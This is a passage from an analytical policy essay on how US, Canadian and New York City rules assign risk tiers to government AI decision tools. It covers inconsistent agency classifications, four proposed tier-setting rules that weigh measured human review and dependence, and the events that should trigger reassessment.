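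The justifications that agencies did write were often generic. Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among 109 justifications. The Justice Department used the same sentence, a restatement of OMB's definition, for all 32 of its entries. The department had classified one of those tools, a LexisNexis search product, as rights-impacting the year before, and it described the tool's outputs identically in both years.

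Two agencies can also classify the same tool differently. PATTERN scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, while the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not.

Agencies can also revise their entries during the year. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its recorded information about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool in use since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a high-impact use from the minimum safeguards.

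Agencies report common tasks done with commercial software, such as summarising long documents, on a separate form that covers the whole agency, so many everyday uses never get an individual entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires one if the use is high-impact, but someone must first notice that staff have begun deciding cases from the summaries.

Classifying an AI use correctly doesn't guarantee protection. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. Veterans Affairs had left the question blank for all its entries, though it filled in most of its missing answers on safeguards after the April 2026 deadline.

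### Honest disagreement and avoidance

Some of these differences are probably honest. "A principal basis" is a vague phrase, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether a search tool meets it. An official might also assess 32 similar tools carefully and then paste the same conclusion into each entry. The changes did not all go in one direction either, as Homeland Security moved an airport screening tool up to high-impact in July.

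Two HHS entries show how hard it is to tell whether an agency has changed what a tool does or only how it describes the tool. In 2024, the department listed a tool that would read reports of concern about children released from its care and recommend which to handle first. A similar 2025 entry describes software that only extracts facts and checks that the forms are complete. If the software no longer ranks the reports, the lower risk class is reasonable. If HHS changed only the description, the software may still influence the order in which staff handle the reports.

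Avoidance is a more likely explanation when the class falls but the described use stays the same, or when an agency deletes its evidence along with the label. Neither pattern proves intent. An official may have cleared the safeguard fields because they no longer seemed to apply.

Das and colleagues recommend that whenever a use enters or leaves the stricter class, the agency name the office responsible, describe the evidence it considered, and explain whether the system, the criteria or only the record has changed. This remedy doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. Under it, HHS would have to disclose whether its software still ranked the reports.

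### New York's test of influence

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers, including city agencies, to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools and to notify applicants. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including conclusions reached by a person. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit.

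Official weights are also a poor guide to a tool's influence. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, so the tool seems to fall outside the law. If interviewers give every applicant between 70 and 75 points, the interview can change an applicant's total by at most 3 points. If the tool's scores range from 20 to 95, the tool can change the total by up to 30 points, so it largely determines the ranking.

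For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. They could not conclude that the rest had broken the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have kept its audit private. Nearly all the published audits reported results above the usual warning line for discrimination, at which one group's selection rate is four-fifths of another's. That may be because employers with worse results did not publish them.

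Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This also avoids the law's duties, but it does so honestly because there is no longer a tool to audit.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a state audit that called New York City's enforcement of the law "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

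### Four rules for setting the tier

A government could treat review and dependence in at least four ways. The rules below, including their pass marks and limits, are a synthesis and not any government's policy. Suppose there are four tiers, with tier 4 the strictest, and the harm from a wrongful suspension puts the fraud tool in tier 3. The careful office corrects 57% of wrong flags and has a team that can select 300 claims a day by hand. The hurried office corrects 6% and has disbanded its team.

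The simplest rule sets the tier by consequence alone, so both offices are in tier 3. Like the EU's classification by intended purpose, it prevents agencies from getting a lower tier by making optimistic claims about their staff. But it also doesn't lower the careful office's tier for the time its caseworkers spend. California's law is close to this rule, and its first inventory shows that the rule still fails if nobody checks the agencies' answers.

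A second rule lowers the tier by one if the agency promises review. Both offices can truthfully write that a caseworker confirms every flag, so both move to tier 2. This is the worst of the four rules because it relaxes the safeguards for an office that catches almost no errors and gives that office no reason to check how well its review works.

The third rule lowers the tier by at most one, and only for human review whose effectiveness has been measured. Suppose that, to qualify, caseworkers must catch at least 220 of 400 errors placed in their queue, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate just above 50%. Their corrections must also prevent more harm than their wrong overrides cause. The careful office would catch about 227 errors on average and could move to tier 2. The hurried office would catch about 24 and stay in tier 3.

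The one-tier limit matters because staff who catch errors planted in a test may still miss a new kind of fault. The lower tier must also keep the review and the testing compulsory, or the agency could use its good result to justify stopping both.

A fourth rule raises the tier as an office depends more on the system, regardless of how well staff review its output. It might add a tier if a ten-day outage would leave more than half of the claims unselected. Such an outage would leave 1,000 of 4,000 claims unselected in the careful office, which would stay in tier 3, and all 4,000 in the hurried office, which would move to tier 4.

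| Rule | Careful review, working manual process | Nominal review, no manual process | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alone | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | How staff use the tool |
| Credit for promised review | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Whether staff keep the promise |
| Credit for measured review, one tier at most | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Whether the agency could work without the tool |
| Increase for dependence | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | How many errors staff catch |

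A higher tier under the fourth rule still allows an agency to rely on a good tool. It could require a tested fallback and a limit on how many cases a new version handles at first, like HMRC's cap of 50 enquiries a week. An agency that depends heavily on a tool needs both, even if the tool is accurate.

The third and fourth rules conflict if an office reviews carefully but has no manual process. One would put its tool in tier 2 and the other in tier 4. It is better to give credit for measured review only while the manual process works, and to add a tier when it doesn't, than to average the two results, because careful review doesn't help claims that go unselected during an outage. The careful office with a working manual process would then be in tier 2 and the hurried one in tier 4. The office with good review but no fallback would also be in tier 4, which is harsh, but it could leave that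 tier by rebuilding its manual team.

### Green's condition and its costs

The third rule borrows from Green, whose proposal is much stricter. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show that people can oversee it. It would test people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and plan how to monitor oversight after launch. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm went into use.

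Green's model for local government is the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the city council votes on surveillance technology after a public meeting. The default is to reject the algorithm if the evidence is missing. Green also argues that good oversight cannot justify an unjust use of an algorithm, and may even make that use harder to oppose. A high correction rate should therefore never count in favour of a tool that the agency should not use at all.

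The agency rightly bears the burden of proof, since it controls the evidence and benefits from a favourable answer. The obvious objections are cost, delay and small caseloads.

Cost is the weakest objection for a large agency. At five minutes each, 400 test cases would take caseworkers about 33 hours. Designing realistic cases and keeping them separate from real payments would take longer, but the expense would still be small for an office that handles 100,000 flags. Smaller agencies have a stronger objection. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, warns that US agencies already differ in their ability to carry out OMB's rules, and that poorly resourced ones may struggle to build even the basic processes.

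Delay can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. If a tool would make 7,000 fewer mistakes a year than unaided caseworkers, as in the earlier example, delaying it six months for tests and hearings would mean about 3,500 extra mistakes. This is a serious argument against requiring proof before a tool is adopted, but not against requiring it before the tool gets a lower tier, because the agency could launch the tool under the stricter safeguards and apply for the lower tier once it had results. Those results would also come from real caseworkers with a real workload, which laboratory tests cannot reproduce.

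Small caseloads are the hardest problem. The grants office with 2,000 recommendations a year and a 1% error rate would need 20 years to see 400 real errors. If it added 400 artificial errors in one year, a sixth of its cases would be tests. Ten similar offices could pool their results, but the average might be good even if nobody at one of them reads the files. A small office should usually go without the credit, and the government could keep the burden reasonable by requiring less paperwork for tools that affect few people.

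### Events that should reopen the tier

An annual review would miss a change made the week after it. The events in this table are also a synthesis, and the benefits agency's figures are examples.

| Event | When to reassess | Tier in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The correction rate falls | As soon as caseworkers catch fewer than 200 of 400 placed errors | The credit for review ends |
| The agency cuts staff or raises targets | Before caseworkers get more flags a day than in the last test | The credit ends until they pass a new test |
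| Staff find a new use for the output | Before the new use starts | The new use gets a tier based on its own consequences |
| The supplier or agency changes the model, threshold or data | Before the new version affects anyone | The credit ends if the outputs change materially |
| A planned period without the tool fails | On the day the manual team misses its minimum | The tool moves up a tier until the team passes |

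Staff cuts should trigger a review of the tier on their own, because the next test might be months away. In the earlier example, raising the daily target from 84 flags to 140 halved the correction rate. A manager can foresee such an increase in workload when drawing up the rota.

A new use can be easy to miss because the software stays the same. If the benefits agency began sending its fraud scores to a housing office that decides on evictions, the same score would have a far more serious effect. The housing staff might also lack access to the file that caseworkers use to check the score.

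Model changes are harder to define because suppliers may update their software every few weeks. The agency could run a fixed set of past claims through the old and new versions and compare the results claim by claim. Comparing only the overall share of flagged claims is not enough, because HMRC's unplanned switch to five years of travel data did not show up in that share.

The agency should also reassess the tier when the model improves. A better model leaves fewer errors for staff to correct, so the careful office's wrong overrides could start to cause more harm than its corrections prevent. The agency should check whether this has happened before it keeps the credit.

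### Who decides, and how much evidence they need

The manager who runs the tool should be able to raise its tier immediately, without permission. Someone outside the programme should review the raw test results and decide whether to lower it. In a US agency, this reviewer could be the chief AI officer, provided that officer is not responsible for promoting the tool. Green's public vote suits the original decision to adopt the tool, but it would be too slow to repeat for every change in staffing.

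A yearly test is a reasonable minimum for a large office. If a quarter of caseworkers leave each year, nearly half the team will have left within two years of a test.

Moving a system to a lower tier should take more evidence than moving it to a higher one, because a tier that is too low can do more harm. A tier that is too high wastes staff time on tests and paperwork, but one that is too low can cause households to lose their income and may also remove the monitoring that would reveal the mistake. The agency also has an interest in the lower tier, so its evidence for a lower tier deserves more scrutiny.

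An office must catch at least 220 errors to earn the credit and loses it if it catches fewer than 200. Between those figures, the tool keeps its current tier, so small random changes in the count do not move it up and down every year.

The careful office would have about a 75% chance of earning the credit. Once it had the credit, it would have only about a 0.3% chance of losing it by bad luck in any one test. An office that really catches 50% would have about a 3% chance of earning the credit, or about 10% if it could take the test four times and report the best result, so the agency should count every attempt.

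This caution would cause one in four applications from the careful office to fail even though its review was good. If agencies find that they rarely benefit from good review, they may stop funding it. The official who decides should therefore have a deadline and give written reasons for a refusal.

### Reassessment in Canada and the United States

Canada's directive requires departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. This covers a new use of the output and many changes to the model. It doesn't clearly cover staff cuts, because the software does the same job for the same purpose after half the reviewers have left. It also doesn't mention a fall in the correction rate or a period when staff tried to work without the tool and failed.

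US policy on reassessing risk has become looser. According to Langevin's comparison, OMB's 2024 memorandum required continuous monitoring and regular re-evaluation of risks. Its 2025 replacement requires each impact assessment to include a schedule and procedures for reassessment, but lets the agency decide how often and how thoroughly to reassess. An agency could therefore include all five events in its procedures, or set a distant date and include none of them.

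The US requirement also applies only to uses that an agency has already classed as high-impact. OMB sets no deadline for reviewing a decision that a tool is not high-impact. The simplest improvement would be to have agencies review these decisions annually, as with waivers.

Neither country requires more evidence for moving down than for moving up. A Canadian department can reach a lower level at its next assessment by collecting a few more mitigation points, and a US agency can drop a tool from the high-impact class without publishing a reason if the agency does not list the tool as presumed high-impact. Canada could close much of its gap by also requiring an update when staffing or review changes. In the US, OMB could require a public explanation for every downgrade, as Das and colleagues recommend, and ask for evidence of how staff actually use the output.
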